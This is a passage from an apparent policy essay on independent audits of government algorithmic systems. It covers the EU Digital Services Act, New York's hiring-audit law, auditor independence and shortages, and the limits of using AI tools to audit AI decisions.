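Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further than New York's law. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether a company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates and explaining how it chooses what to show people. The company must give them access to its data and premises and answer their questions.

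The Act also has stricter rules on independence. An auditor can't sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The fee can't depend on the result. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. The European Commission can fine companies that break the Act up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, which gives the findings more force than the Dutch court's.

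Companies published the first of these audit reports in late 2024, and large accounting firms carried out most of the audits. The reports show that outsiders can gain access to very large companies and criticise them in public. They are weaker evidence that audits make the platforms safer, because the Commission was investigating several of the same companies at the time and any improvement could have come from those investigations.

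Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405, both from 2026, are part of newer legislation that covers companies developing the most advanced AI models, not the agencies that use systems to make decisions. An audit of a developer might show that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities and kept its safety promises, but not whether a benefits office with the model built into its software was calculating carers' earnings correctly. A public agency needs its own audit to check that, even if its supplier has passed one.

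### Who chooses and pays the auditor

| Audit | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor checks | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review at US banks | The bank | Whether the model is sound and performs as expected | The bank decides |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | The court, with public money | Basic requirements for managing an algorithm | Publication; ministers decide |
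| New York City's hiring law | The employer or the tool's vendor | Selection rates by sex and race | The employer publishes a summary |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | The company's duties under the Act | The company acts or explains; the Commission can impose fines |

None of these centres on re-deciding a random sample of cases, the step that would show how often a system is wrong about individuals.

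In three of the four, the audited organisation selects and pays its own auditors. To limit the conflict of interest, New York's law bars auditors who helped develop, sell or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the city neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them, according to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, and an auditor with no shares in the employer may still want to be hired again the next year.

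The best evidence that auditors' independence matters comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. A smokestack reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about a carer's pay.

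A government could copy all three measures. Agencies would pay into a common fund, a public audit office would assign the auditors, and a second team would decide again a few of the cases that the first team had passed. The second team would also help estimate the auditors' error rate, which hardly anyone measures now.

Independent auditors know less about a system than insiders do, and the people they examine control what they see. Gerchick and colleagues report that auditors working under New York's law told researchers they had trouble getting the data they needed. A bank's internal reviewers, by contrast, can talk to the developers every day. It makes sense to have an internal team check each change to a system and an outside team check the internal team's work every year or two.

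### A shortage of auditors

Nobody seems to have counted how many people can do this work, but a rough calculation suggests that governments would need more of them than they have. The Dutch government had 120 AI systems in regular use in 2024. Re-deciding 300 cases for each system, at 600 hours per system, would take auditors 72,000 hours, or about 43 full-time posts. Auditing each system once every three years would take about 14 posts. These estimates leave out the technical work and assume that every system decides individual cases. The Court of Audit examined nine algorithms in its 2022 review. At nine a year, auditing 120 would take more than 13 years.

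An auditor who can judge a carer's earnings can't necessarily judge whether a driver with epilepsy is fit to hold a licence. An audit office would therefore do better to keep a small permanent team of statisticians and technologists, whom governments already find hard to recruit, and bring in different specialists for each audit. For benefits, these could include tribunal members, charity advisers and retired officers. But the office won't be able to find such specialists if the whole profession has lost the skill.

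Audits can help maintain that skill because the auditors decide cases without the software. If six specialists share the 600 decisions in the example, each gets 100 unaided cases a year. That may not be enough practice on its own for a difficult skill, but officers who always work with recommendations get no such practice. An agency could lend officers to audits of other agencies that apply similar rules. The officers would get practice that their own jobs no longer provide, without auditing their own department.

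### Using AI to audit AI

If human auditors are scarce, AI tools might do some of the work, and several parts of it suit them well. A tool can compare a system's code with its documentation, which could have revealed the mismatched threshold in RisCanvi, the Catalan prison software. It can recalculate every score from the original data and look for groups with unusual results. It can also run the system on pairs of files that differ in one detail, such as nationality, to see whether the recommendation changes. People can easily check most of these findings once the tool has flagged them.

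Re-deciding cases is harder to delegate to AI. An AI tool can examine all 10,000 proposed debts instead of 300, which removes sampling uncertainty. But it will give a precise wrong answer if it makes the same mistakes as the system, which could easily happen if both use a similar model or if the tool was trained on the agency's past decisions. A tool that had followed the Department for Work and Pensions' guidance on carers' earnings would have confirmed unlawful debts in every file it checked.

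In another invented example, the system is wrong in 200 of the 10,000 cases. An AI tool marks 500 cases as suspect, and human auditors find that 40 of them are wrong. If they stopped there, they would report an error rate of 0.4%. They also decide a random 300 of the 9,500 unmarked cases and find 5 more errors, which implies about 160 errors among the unmarked cases and about 200 in total, or 2%. The estimate is rough, since 5 errors in 300 would be consistent with anything from about 50 to 370 errors among the unmarked cases. But even 50 is more than the 40 found among the marked cases, so the tool has probably missed more errors than it found.

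The tool still helped the auditors find 40 people with wrong debts, while they would have found about 10 in a random sample of 500. It is better at finding errors than at proving that few remain, and an audit office should report the errors found separately from any estimate of how many remain.

An AI tool may be more accurate than human auditors at some kinds of case. The audit office can test this by having a panel of experts examine the cases on which the tool and the auditors disagree, along with some on which they agree. If the tool does better, it should decide more of the cases. But when the dispute is about what the law means, as it was with Robodebt, agreement between two machines doesn't settle it, and someone has to be able to argue the point in court.

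The people who check the tool are as exposed to automation bias, skill erosion and missed learning as the officers who use the original system. Adding a second tool to check the first would only create the same problem for the people who check the second. At some point in the chain, people have to decide a random sample of cases themselves, before they see any machine's answer.
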